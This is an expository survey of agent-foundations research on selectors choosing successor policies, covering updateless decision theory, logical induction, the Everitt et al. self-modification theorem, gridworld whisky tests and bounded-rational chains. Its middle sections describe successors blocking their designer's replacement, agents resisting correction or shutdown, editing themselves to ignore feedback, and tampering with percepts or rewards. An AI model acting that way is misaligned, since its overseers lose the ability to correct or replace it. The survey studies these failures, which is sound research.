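# Self-modification and lock-in in agents that select successor policies

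## Selectors, successors and policies

An agent sometimes has to decide in advance how a later, more capable agent will act. The later agent may be the same agent after it has learned more, or a separate system that the first agent builds. One question in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how a reasoner that is part of the world can form beliefs and make decisions, is when such a choice does what its maker wanted. The *selector* is the agent, or the earlier stage of an agent, that makes the choice. The *successor* is the later agent that carries it out. The selector gives the successor a *policy*, a rule or program that maps what the successor observes or believes to what it does. A policy can be a short table with one line per observation, or a large piece of software whose outputs nobody has worked out beforehand. Most of the problems come from policies of the second kind.

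The selector has all the power at the start, since it decides what successor to make, but the successor is far more intelligent, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems that face agents smaller than the world they reason about. Their description covers both a designer who builds a tool and a single agent that learns over the years. They see no deep difference between these cases, because for an agent inside the world, its own future self is one more part of the environment. However, a later self starts with the earlier self's goals, which may then drift, whereas a newly built system has whatever goals its designer managed to give it, and the designer may be unable to specify the intended goals exactly.

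### Changing later decisions without editing code

Self-modification here means any choice that changes how the agent will decide later, whether or not the agent rewrites its source code. Suppose a program follows any rule it finds in its memory and otherwise picks the action with the highest expected value. At noon it stores a rule for the evening. Its code has not changed, but for some observations its evening action now differs from the one it would otherwise have computed. An edit to the code or an order to a deputy could have produced the same difference.

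In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for research partners, Demski writes that people usually imagine the predecessor and successor as the same agent at different times, in which case the subject is self-modification. His own work has gradually widened what counts as self-modification. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask which properties "tile", meaning that agents with the property have no motive to remove it from their later selves, and they treat self-modifying actions as a distinct class with known and certain effects. A follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the distinct class and instead assigns every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, as Demski explains in his *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026).

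An agent has a motive to change its later decisions when it can foresee disagreeing with them. Decision theorists call this disagreement dynamic inconsistency. LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of a person who is indifferent between $100 in one week and $200 in two weeks, but clearly prefers the $200 when both dates are a year later. As the dates approach, that preference weakens to indifference, which the earlier self would like to prevent.

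Impatience is only one cause. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that follows causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, which rates an action by what it causes. Someone is about to copy the agent and set it against its copy in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Before the copying, the agent calculates that if it rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will cooperate too and it will earn 2 instead of 1, so it rewrites itself. If it misses that chance, it declines the same change after the copying, even though its preferences are the same, because it now regards the copy's choice as something it cannot affect.

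Soares and Fallenstein also work out that such an agent, if it could modify itself, would become one that chooses from then on by the causal picture as it stood at the moment of the change. This successor does well in every problem of the kind that starts after the change but still does badly in those that started before it, for instance when a blackmailer already holds a copy of the original source code. The selector passes this weakness on to its successor, and its own standards do not count it as a mistake.

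### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gives the standard example of a conflict between an earlier and a later stage of one agent. The original stakes were 100 and 10,000 dollars, but smaller sums make the arithmetic easier. A reliable and honest predictor, usually called Omega, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, Omega gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin lands heads.

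Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = 45 dollars, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Once the agent knows that the coin landed heads, paying costs 10 dollars and brings in nothing, because Omega gives out money only on tails. The conflict can arise even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If Omega predicts correctly with probability *p*, whether the agent would pay or refuse, the paying policy is worth 100*p* − 55 dollars more than the refusing policy, so it is better when *p* is above 0.55.

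The conflict also arises without a fanciful predictor, as in an equivalent card game from Demski and Garrabrant. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. When her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she shows every low card, Bob can infer that any hidden card is high, and she loses a full dollar whenever she draws one. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Hiding a low card therefore loses her money in that round, even though the policy of always hiding costs less on average.

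Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory, the two best-known decision theories, refuse to pay Omega after heads, but would have agreed if asked early enough. According to LessWrong, how early differs between the two. A causal agent agrees if asked before Omega scans it and refuses if asked afterwards, even while the result of the toss is still unknown. An evidential agent rates an action by the outcomes it would expect on learning that it takes that action. It agrees until it learns that the coin fell heads, provided it regards its own choice as correlated with Omega's simulation of it. Either agent would therefore gain from a chance to bind itself in advance.

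An *updateless* agent has no need to, because it chooses by the expected value computed from an earlier state of belief and uses its observations only to find out which line of its policy applies. It therefore pays. Soares and Fallenstein defend this method with a dominance argument: an agent that selects policies can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, by selecting the policy that does so, but the reverse is not always possible. Selecting policies therefore scores higher where the two methods differ.

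The argument is sound as far as it goes, but "higher" here means higher as judged before the toss, and the dispute is about whether to judge from that point. Someone who thinks an agent in the heads world should care only about that world can accept every number above and still refuse to pay. Both sides can still accept that if an agent could modify itself before the toss, and before any scan, it would turn itself into one that pays. That is nearly enough for a theory of selectors, because a selector is by definition in that earlier position.

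### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, or UDT, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He modeled the agent as an algorithm S that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. The world is a program that calls S, and the agent may be unsure which program the world is. For each candidate Y, the algorithm forms a probability distribution P_Y over the possible runs *r* of the world, supposing that S returns Y when it receives X. It then returns the Y that maximizes the sum of P_Y(*r*) × U(*r*) over all runs, where U(*r*) is the utility of a run. The algorithm omits the usual step of setting the probability of runs that contradict X to zero.

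In more standard notation, *o* is an observation, *a* is an action, π is a policy, and E is the expectation under the earlier beliefs.

- An agent that updates takes the *a* that maximises E[U | *o*, *a*].
- UDT 1.0, on seeing *o*, takes the *a* that maximises E[U | π(*o*) = *a*].
- UDT 1.1 first finds the policy π* that maximises E[U | π], and on seeing *o* it does π*(*o*).

In counterfactual mugging both versions of UDT pay, since E[U | π(heads) = pay] is 45 and E[U | π(heads) = refuse] is zero. They can choose differently when the best response to one observation depends on the response to another. In an example from LessWrong, an experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and lets it choose between 10 and 20 dollars. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose a UDT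 1.0 agent sees heads, treats its two responses as independent, and assigns probability *q* to taking 10 after tails. Then taking 10 is worth 10*q* and taking 20 is worth 20(1 − *q*), so it takes 10 whenever *q* is above two thirds. If the agent would hold the corresponding belief after tails, it gets 10 dollars every time, and each response is optimal given the other. UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies as wholes and chooses to take 20 after either result.

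Dai at first assumed that choosing the best response to each input would produce the best policy. He found a counterexample himself and published a fix in 2010.

The repair takes a lot of computation. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, a 2024 essay that opens a series on making UDT computable, estimates how many policies the agent must compare. With a set A of actions, a set O of observations and *n* time steps, there are roughly |O|ⁿ histories at which the agent may have to act, and so about |A| to the power |O|ⁿ policies. With two observations and two actions, five steps give 31 decision points and about two billion policies. Ten steps give 1,023 points, and the number of policies has 308 digits. Without further assumptions about the world, no clever search can avoid this comparison, because for any policy there is some environment that rewards that policy alone and punishes every other. The essay's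 more basic worry is that the agent knows little at the start of time and may neither decide well nor foresee what will come up.

### Uncertainty about logic

Everything so far assumes that the agent can work out what follows from its beliefs. Dai left this as an open problem and, for the time being, assumed that his algorithm has access to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities. The problem matters because ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1, so an agent that obeys it exactly knows the result of every computation before carrying it out. A real agent has *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the results of computations it has not yet done, even when it knows all the facts that determine them.

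Ordinary updating, in which an agent starts with some probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in, works badly for mathematical statements. Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so the agent starts without a correct hypothesis, and its beliefs swing back and forth as proofs accumulate. The agent also cannot pass the usual test of sound belief, that nobody can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose, because anyone who has worked out more consequences than the agent can always construct such bets.

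Logical induction, developed by Garrabrant and several colleagues, weakens the test by counting only bets that a fairly quick computation could find. A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that meets this weaker test. It produces a sequence of probability tables P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, each of which covers finitely many statements and takes a finite amount of work to compute. The probabilities are like market prices. Simple betting programs trade shares that pay one dollar if a statement is true, and the algorithm sets the prices so that no sufficiently fast program can keep winning without limit while risking only a bounded loss. If the prices kept showing an error that a fast program could detect, some program could exploit it for unlimited profit, so the error cannot persist. The probability of a provable statement tends to 1 and that of a refutable one to 0. These guarantees apply only in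 the long run, so any particular early table may be badly wrong.

When an agent chooses a policy from an earlier state of belief, its choice can depend on which stage it uses. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a remote digit of π, with even standing for heads. A stage that has not computed the digit, but has seen enough digits to expect no pattern, gives "even" a probability of one half, so it values the paying policy at 45 dollars as before. A much later stage has computed that the digit is even and values paying at −10. A very early stage might give "even" a probability of 0.95 for no good reason. It would then value the paying policy at 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 10 = −4.50, and the agent would refuse to pay. The agent switches from paying to refusing when the probability of "even" rises above 10/11. The instruction "decide as your earlier self would have wanted" is therefore incomplete unless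 it specifies how early. In early policy selection, Demski's attempt to complete it, a logical inductor that has run briefly chooses how to use the beliefs of one that has run for longer.

The same device can represent two different agents. According to his mentoring page at MATS, a research-training programme, Abram Demski models human scientific and philosophical progress as one inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when one should trust the other.

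### Handing over to something one does not understand

Garrabrant (2017) argues in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* that logical uncertainty makes updateless choice a different and harder problem. He uses "robust delegation" to mean the problem a limited agent faces when it wants a more powerful agent to do what it wants. He notes that in most applications the limited agent is a human and the more powerful agent is an AI.

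He starts from the toy models in which updateless choice is well defined. In these models, the agent knows all of logic from the beginning and learns only empirical facts, such as how a coin fell. It is already as capable as it will ever be. It can write out a complete policy for its later stages to follow blindly, so in a sense only the initial agent makes decisions.

If the first stage is not logically omniscient, later stages learn the results of computations as well as empirical facts, so they become more capable than the stage that chose their policy. The first stage cannot store a table that maps every possible logical discovery to an action, but it can choose a complicated program to run later. It then defers to a more powerful agent that it does not understand, whereas a logically omniscient selector defers to a simple policy that it understands. A designer who builds a system smarter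 than herself is in the same position as the limited selector.

Garrabrant adds that any solution would need a single centre of control to govern the agent throughout, if the agent is never to conflict with its own past. The centre must be simple enough for the agent to follow in its early stages, and the agent must still follow it in its late stages, when it is powerful, so that it uses its power on the centre's behalf.

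This argument is informal, runs to a few paragraphs, and relies heavily on the word "simple". The table for ten steps with two observations has 1,023 lines, and finding the best such table means comparing a 308-digit number of candidates. The result is simple to follow, but only a selector with unlimited computing power could have written it. This does not undermine Garrabrant's contrast, which concerns whether the selector knows what it is handing over, but it does mean that the easy case is easy only in theory. A selector could also understand its successor partially. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, a driver who plans a route to an unfamiliar city leaves the individual steps to her later self, and has good reason to. A selector might likewise have grounds to trust a program whose outputs it cannot predict. What those grounds could be for a successor much cleverer than the selector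 is an open question.

### Removal and lock-in

A selector in this position can fail in two ways. The policy it selects may end the selector's ability to influence or replace the successor, which is called *removal of the selector*. Or the policy may stay in force even though better information would favour another, which is called *lock-in*.

An updateless agent ignores information on purpose, so lock-in must be distinguished from ordinary commitment. When the coin lands heads and the agent pays, the policy is working as intended, because the selector foresaw heads and gave it full weight. But suppose the successor learns that Omega never pays anyone. The paying policy then loses 10 dollars on half of all tosses and gains nothing, so its expected value is −5 dollars. If the selector wrote "pay when asked, whatever else you learn", the successor is locked into paying. A better policy would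 have included an exception for this discovery, but the selector could write exceptions only for discoveries it could imagine. Demski and Garrabrant make the same complaint about UDT in general, which they say makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations.

As an example of removal, suppose a designer builds a successor to play Omega's game many times on her behalf. The successor works out that Omega's predictions depend on whether it will still be paying when the coin lands, and that its designer may lose confidence after a run of losses and replace it with a program that refuses to pay. Blocking the replacement would then raise the expected winnings. If the selected policy allows that step, the designer has no further say, and if the successor has misjudged Omega, she can no longer correct the mistake. Here removal makes lock-in more likely. The failures can also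 occur separately. A successor might remove its designer's control and still learn and revise its plans well by its own standards, if not by hers. A designer might also keep full power to replace a bad policy but never use it, because the information showing that the policy is bad stays in the successor and does not reach her.

The obvious way to protect the selector from removal is to prevent the successor from changing who may give it orders, by what channel, and what it must never do. But each of these fixed clauses reflects what the selector understood when it wrote them, and the more of them there are, the less the successor can improve the policy through later learning. Letting the successor revise the policy as it learns protects against this lock-in, but if it may revise everything, it could also revise the clauses that keep the selector in charge.

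The general argument for leaving decisions to the later stage has a weak point that shows how the two dangers are linked. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, a later essay in the same series on UDT, identifies the argument's key assumption, which is that the value of deciding on any action now is no greater than the value one expects the later self to assign to it if one waits. If this holds, waiting is never worse, because the later self can pick whichever action then looks best. The assumption fails when an opponent can see a commitment made today but cannot work out what the later self will do, and when the later self's estimates are predictably wrong. A selector that expects its successor to err in a known direction therefore has a good reason to fix the decision now, but this expectation is also an early belief, and the successor may be the first to learn that it was false.

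## Choosing whose values judge the change

A selector that compares possible successors has to score the futures they would bring about. The score depends on whose values the selector uses, because a successor may have values of its own, and on whose behaviour it predicts, because the successor will act on its own policy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) work out the consequences of different choices on both points in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They start from Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. They prove a version of this for one kind of agent. Two other kinds do not protect their goals, and a designer who forgets about self-modification is likely to build one of these.

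### Actions that name the next policy

In the usual model of reinforcement learning, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns a *percept*, which is whatever the agent observes. The *history* is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy here takes the whole history as its input, so an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns from experience is still following a single policy. Everitt and colleagues therefore do not count such learning as self-modification.

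The model allows self-modification by giving every action two parts: something the agent does in the world, such as a chess move, and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that names its current policy again stays unchanged. The model uses names because there are always more policies than actions to choose them with, so some policies have no name. Computer programs are a natural choice for the names.

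In a second version of the model, the action specifies a new utility function, and the successor follows whatever policy is best by that function. This is no more restrictive, because any policy is the best one for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility to doing what the policy prescribes and zero to anything else.

A utility function *u* gives each history a number between 0 and 1. The agent adds these numbers over all future steps with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The total is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The agent can adopt any named policy at any step, without penalty and knowing the effect, which is more than a real agent could do. Everitt and colleagues also assume that percepts and utilities depend only on what the agent does in the world, not on the modifications themselves. They measure performance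 by u₁, the agent's initial utility function, and assume that u₁ captures what the designer wants.

### Three ways to score the future

Suppose at step *t* the agent considers an action that would replace its utility function uₜ with uₜ₊₁, or its policy πₜ with πₜ₊₁. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by how each values such an action.

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
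- An *ignorant* agent scores every future step by its present function uₜ, and predicts the future as if its present policy would go on choosing the actions.
- A *realistic* agent also scores every step by uₜ, but predicts that πₜ₊₁ will choose the next action, and that the policy named by πₜ₊₁ will choose the one after.

Let *h* be the history that results from the action, E the expectation under the agent's beliefs, and V(*h*) the value of everything that comes later. The hedonistic agent values the action at E[uₜ₊₁(*h*) + γV(*h*)]. The ignorant and realistic agents value it at E[uₜ(*h*) + γV(*h*)], but the ignorant agent calculates V(*h*) assuming the present policy, and the realistic agent calculates it assuming πₜ₊₁.

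The paper's running example is a generally intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface. At each step it receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. The program discovers a bug that lets it submit a command to replace its utility function with the constant 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and honest play earns 0.6 per step. A program with a constant utility function has no reason to prefer one move to another, so assume it submits nonsense and earns 0 under the original function.

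| Agent | Utility function used | Policy predicted | Score for rewriting | Score for staying unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | each step's own | present or future | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | present | present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | present | future | 0 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent compares 10 with 6 and rewrites itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in general, no policy scores higher for such an agent than one that keeps setting its utility to 1, because that policy reaches the ceiling of 1/(1 − γ) whatever happens on the board. This holds whether or not the agent correctly predicts how it will behave afterwards. In the worst case, the rewritten program aims only to survive so that it can keep receiving utility from its new function, and it could be hard to stop. In a milder case, it is indifferent to being switched off.

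The ignorant agent scores the two options equally. It predicts that its present policy will keep playing good chess after the rewrite, so self-modification never changes its score. If it happens to rewrite itself, its actual utility under u₁ falls from 6 to 0. It might just as easily damage its own hardware, since it expects to carry on as before.

The realistic agent uses its present values to score the future in which it rewrites itself. That future scores 0, compared with 6 if it stays unchanged, so the agent does not modify itself. It would accept a successor only if that successor earned at least 0.6 per step by the original function.

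### Why the realistic agent's changes are harmless

The main theorem is that if the first policy π₁ is optimal for a realistic agent, every policy the agent later adopts chooses actions exactly as good, by u₁, as those π₁ would have chosen in the same situation.

The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the current policy acts optimally by u₁, and a possible successor would do worse than π₁ after some percept. After every other percept, the successor can at best equal π₁, because π₁ is optimal. The model gives every percept a positive probability, so naming this successor has a strictly lower expected value than naming π₁, and the current policy does not name it. The successor it does name must therefore be optimal too, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

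Under the theorem, an agent may still adopt a faster program that behaves in the same way. Its utility function does not have to penalize self-modification, which would also have blocked such improvements. Earlier work by Bill Hibbard had shown only that *some* optimal policy does not modify itself, which is true even of ignorant agents. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues covers all optimal policies, however they break ties. It applies only to histories that the agent reaches, so a successor may contain terrible instructions for situations that cannot arise. In the vocabulary of Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, optimality by u₁ tiles in this model.

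Everitt and colleagues' theorem excludes environments that respond to a modification as such. Counterfactual mugging is such an environment, because adopting a policy of paying on heads changes what the agent sees on tails, although the agent does nothing different there. Some agents can therefore gain by binding themselves before the toss without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also does not cover a selector whose successor will meet others who can read or predict its policy.

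It also does not cover tampering with percepts. A realistic chess program will not replace its utility function, but it might alter the software that reports the state of the board so that every game looks like a win.

### Present values that need correcting

A realistic agent protects u₁ just as firmly when u₁ is wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent will resist if its designers find a mistake in u₁ and try to change it. The incentive to avoid shutdown is a closely related problem.

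The same reasoning can stop an agent from learning what its designers value. Suppose they plan to replace u₁ with a better function after giving some feedback, and that a successor following the better function would earn only 0.2 per step by u₁. The realistic agent compares 6 with 2 and turns itself into a version that ignores the feedback. This lock-in comes from the same feature that made the agent safe in the chess example. The problem applies to designs in which learning replaces the utility function. Since utility functions in this model take the whole history as input, a designer could instead write u₁ so that it scores a history by what the feedback recorded in it implies. A successor that ignored feedback might then score badly by u₁. The designer would still have to get the rule for interpreting feedback right at the start.

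An agent's beliefs can get stuck in a similar way. An agent that occasionally tries an action it thinks is inferior may discover that its beliefs are wrong. But it expects each such experiment to be a loss, so a realistic agent may install a successor that never experiments. That successor will not find the evidence that would have exposed the mistake.

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes another way an agent can lose its ability to learn through changes it approves of. The agent's utility never falls when its hypotheses fit the data better, and it gets a bonus for a richer set of hypotheses. It can approve one enlargement of that set after another without ever fitting its data less well. If the richness it can reach this way has no limit, no finite amount of data guarantees that what it learns will carry over to new cases. The damage depends on the bonus,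 which a careful designer might leave out. Human corrections are also finite data, and *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), a position paper, argues that oversight fails once an agent has edited itself into a state where corrections no longer generalise.

There is a little evidence about what language-model agents do when they can edit their values. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave coding agents written statements of values and let some of them revise the statements at every iteration. It ran each variant ten times on a programming benchmark. The gap between the highest and lowest of six average scores was three times as wide with fixed values as with editable ones. On a preliminary reading, the revised statements had become longer and more specific to the task. These agents evidently did not preserve their starting values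 as a realistic agent preserves u₁. But the experiment does not test the theorem, because a paragraph in a prompt is much weaker than a utility function and the experiment measured success at the task.

### Whisky and gold

The theorem is about an agent that knows what each modification will do. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested agents that had to learn those effects. They used small grid environments, each for a different safety problem, and the one for self-modification is "whisky and gold". The agent moves one cell at a time, loses 1 point per step and gets 50 points for reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode. A flask of whisky on the way is worth 5 points, but drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate, the share of its moves that it makes at random, to 0.9.

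With four directions to choose from, an agent that has drunk the whisky moves as it intends with probability 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325, and in the opposite direction with probability 0.225. In open space its average progress falls to a tenth of a cell per step. The best course is to walk around the flask. The agent can observe whether it has drunk, and the researchers judge it by the same points it sees.

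Leike and colleagues trained two versions of Rainbow, then a recent deep reinforcement learning system. Both versions estimate the value Q of each action in each situation, but they correct the estimate differently after a step with reward *r*. The first uses Q-learning, which moves the estimate towards *r* + γ max Q, where the maximum is over all actions available next. The second uses Sarsa, which moves it towards *r* + γQ for the action the agent takes next. After a million training steps, the Q-learning version drank the whisky and the Sarsa version avoided it.

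This follows from the formulas. After the whisky, the best plan is still to go straight to the gold, and the maximum in Q-learning assumes the agent can carry it out. Q-learning therefore values drinking as 5 extra points followed by a direct walk, which the drunk agent will hardly ever manage. Sarsa's estimates come from what the agent actually does next, so they include the stumbling. Q-learning makes much the same mistake here as the ignorant agent, because it predicts the future with a policy the agent will not follow.

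The contrast depended on the settings. Leike and colleagues had Rainbow update its estimates from one step of reward at a time because it quickly learned to avoid the whisky when it used three. They also discarded the worst quarter of 20 runs, and they could not include a third algorithm, A2C, because it does not explore by mixing in random moves. The test is better evidence for the mechanism than for general conclusions about the algorithms of 2017.

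Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, later gave the same test to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, describing the flask only as an item worth 5 points. With a fixed prompt, both models took the item and ended with about 1 point. When they could reflect on their rewards after a round of three attempts, they switched to walking around it and scored about 44, although Gallego used only three random seeds. The models could learn from reward alone because the damage lowered their reward, and they could recover from the mistake because each new attempt started sober. A selector that permanently installs a successor has no second attempt, so it must predict the damage.

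Çağatan and Zhao (2026) came closest to testing such foresight. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, they gave four language models the grid and a list of moves, without training them or explaining the rewards. The models' average scores ranged from 43.8 to 47.9, against an estimated maximum of about 45, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model avoided the whisky. Walking around the flask earns 44 in Gallego's grid, so if the layout was the same, the model that averaged 47.9 must have drunk the whisky in at least some episodes and still reached the gold quickly.

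### Agents that optimise imperfectly

The theorem about realistic agents also requires the first policy to be exactly optimal. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study what happens when it is only nearly optimal. They use the same model of self-modification and distinguish four ways of falling short of optimality, in most cases by a small amount ε.

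An *ε-optimiser* chooses actions whose expected discounted value is at most ε below the best available. An *ε-misaligned* agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step. An *ε-ignorant* agent, unrelated to the ignorant agent above, assigns probabilities to its next percept that are wrong by up to ε. An *impatient* agent uses a discount factor γ lower than the correct one, δ. The table gives bounds on how much each can lose, as seen from step *t*, with examples for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. In the last row, *k* is the number of steps over which the agent's own discounting halves a reward's weight.

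| Agent | Bound on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ε-optimiser | the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, all 10 from step 67 |
| ε-misaligned | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 out of 10 |
| ε-ignorant | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 out of 10 |
| Impatient | about (2δᵏ − 1)/(1 − δ) | 87 out of 100, if δ is 0.99 |

Only the first bound grows with time. The other three agents optimise perfectly by their own slightly wrong standards, so they never adopt a successor that looks worse to them, and self-modification adds nothing to their losses. Those losses can still be large from the start. The impatient agent may prefer a reward of 1 for the next six or seven steps to the same reward at every step after that, and so give up most of the reward a patient agent could have had.

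The ε-optimiser's losses compound because of discounting. Measured from the first stage, a shortfall that begins one step later counts for only γ times as much. With γ = 0.9, an agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01 can therefore tolerate a successor that will lose 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011, measured from the successor's own first step. That successor can hand over to one that loses 0.0123, and so on. The tolerated loss doubles roughly every six and a half steps until it reaches the maximum possible loss. Cutting ε to a tenth only delays this by 22 steps.

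Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact by constructing a chain of policies in which each selects the next. With the numbers above, the policies earn full utility for 66 steps and nothing after that. Discounted to the start, the lost utility is worth 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the permitted 0.01.

The bound also holds only on average over what the agent might observe. In an example adapted from the paper, the first percept is a rare one with probability 0.001, and the agent adopts a successor that works well after the common percept but forfeits all later utility as soon as the rare one occurs. The expected loss is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, again within the limit.

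An ε-optimiser that cannot modify itself is supposed to stay within ε of the best at every later step. This is reasonable if one decision procedure with a bounded error makes every choice. But a fixed policy that was merely close to optimal when judged from the start could collapse in the same way at step 67. Self-modification is dangerous here because the agent can hand control to a procedure whose errors nobody has bounded.

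When ε is zero, the bound reduces to the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, with a shorter proof. Tětek and colleagues add that the equality holds only with probability one and that a counterexample to the stronger claim is easy to find. Any counterexample must assign some percept zero probability, which the definition of belief in both papers forbids, so the correction matters only if one drops that condition.

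If an agent has all four defects, its loss is at most the sum of the four bounds. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the ε-optimiser takes more than 900 steps to reach total loss, and an agent is less likely to be too impatient. But the bound for an agent with slightly wrong beliefs rises from 1.65 out of 10 to 99.5 out of 100, because small prediction errors add up over a longer horizon.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would do so badly. Whether the decline counts as a loss depends on whose values are used to judge it. By the discounted values of the first stage, the loss is never more than ε. The collapse at step 67 is a disaster only for someone who cares about step 67 for its own sake. Designers usually do, since they may have introduced discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. The model also leaves out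 outside correction, but this might not help in the worst-case chain, because an operator who watched the agent for the first sixty steps would see perfect behaviour.

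## Choosing how early to select the policy

Everitt and colleagues take the selector's beliefs as given. But a selector with logical uncertainty also has to decide which stage of its beliefs to use when choosing a policy. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) describes early policy selection, which fixes that stage in advance.

### The algorithm

The agent faces a numbered series of decision problems. It cares only about the current problem, but the inductor can learn from how lower-numbered problems turn out. In problem *n*, the agent has time to compute the table Pₙ. The selector is a much earlier stage, *f*(*n*). Demski suggests the logarithm as one possible *f*. With base-2 logarithms, stage 10 selects the policy for problem 1,024, and the policy then uses the beliefs of stage 1,024. The procedure has four steps.

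1. Run the inductor to stage *m* = *f*(*n*).
2. For each program *p* in a finite set Πₙ of candidates, compute Eₘ[U(*x*) | *f*(*x*) = *m*, policy(*x*) = *p*]. This is the utility that the stage-*m* beliefs predict for a problem *x*, given that stage *m* is the selector for *x* and that the agent runs *p*.
3. Choose the program with the highest value, except on occasional exploration rounds, when the agent picks a candidate at random.
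4. Run the inductor to stage *n*, give Pₙ to the chosen program, and take the action it returns.

The formula refers to an unknown problem *x* because *n* may be too large for the early table to contain any statement about it. If *f* rounds the logarithm down, stage 10 selects the program for every problem from 1,024 to 2,047, so it estimates how well a program does across that range. The program can use the true *n* when it runs.

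The useful candidates in Demski's examples are short programs that rely on Pₙ, although a candidate could ignore Pₙ and do all its own reasoning. One takes whichever action has the highest expected utility according to Pₙ. Another, for the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the one Pₙ gives to the other player's cooperation. Most of the reasoning goes into forming the later beliefs, and the selected program only determines how to use them. A selector that chooses such a program understands more of what it is handing over than in Garrabrant's general case. However, the algorithm does not require the winning program to be simple, and Demski would have preferred some structure that made good policies legible.

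The set of candidates has to grow with *n*, or it might never include the best program. If it grows too fast, the selector tends to choose programs whose value it has overestimated. Suppose the early table has a one-in-a-hundred chance of greatly overvaluing any given bad program. The chance that at least one bad program looks better than a good one is about 5 per cent with five bad programs among the candidates, and almost certain with a thousand. Demski relies on the inductor's traders to correct this. If the winning programs were regularly overvalued by an amount δ, a trader could find all the candidates whose estimates lie within some margin smaller than δ of the highest estimate and bet that each is overvalued. It would make money until the bias disappeared. The trader must be able to search the candidates in the time it has, which limits how fast the set can grow. Demski thinks a suitable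 growth rate very probably exists but does not work it out.

The exploration rounds make the agent test beliefs it would otherwise never check, such as a false belief that taking 10 dollars instead of 5 leads to a loss. The early stage must not be able to predict these rounds, because its estimate of what would follow from choosing *p* is unreliable once it is sure that the agent will not choose *p*. The agent can use the early table to make exploration unpredictable, for instance by exploring whenever the table gives "the agent explores this round" a probability below 1 per cent. The table then cannot keep giving exploration such a low probability, because a trader could profit by betting that the agent will explore.

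Anyone who can compute more than the early stage can still predict these rounds, and Demski wants them to. In his earlier essay *Predictable Exploration*, he explains that ordinary exploration teaches an agent only what happens when it acts unexpectedly. If other agents respond to what they expect it to do, it also needs to learn what happens when it follows a policy they can foresee.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

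In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone, called one-boxing, or both that box and a transparent box holding 1,000 dollars. The opaque box holds a million dollars if a predictor expected the agent to one-box, and is empty otherwise. Agent Simulates Predictor is a variant by Gary Drescher in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. In Demski's version, the predictor can run the inductor only to a stage *g*(*n*) below *n*, and fills the opaque box according to how probable one-boxing seems at that stage.

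An agent that waits until stage *n* to decide has enough computing power to work out exactly what the predictor did. It then treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed, and whatever they are, taking both boxes brings 1,000 dollars more. So it takes both, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent gets 1,000 dollars each time. This is nearly a million dollars less than it would get if it had decided with less computing power and taken only the opaque box.

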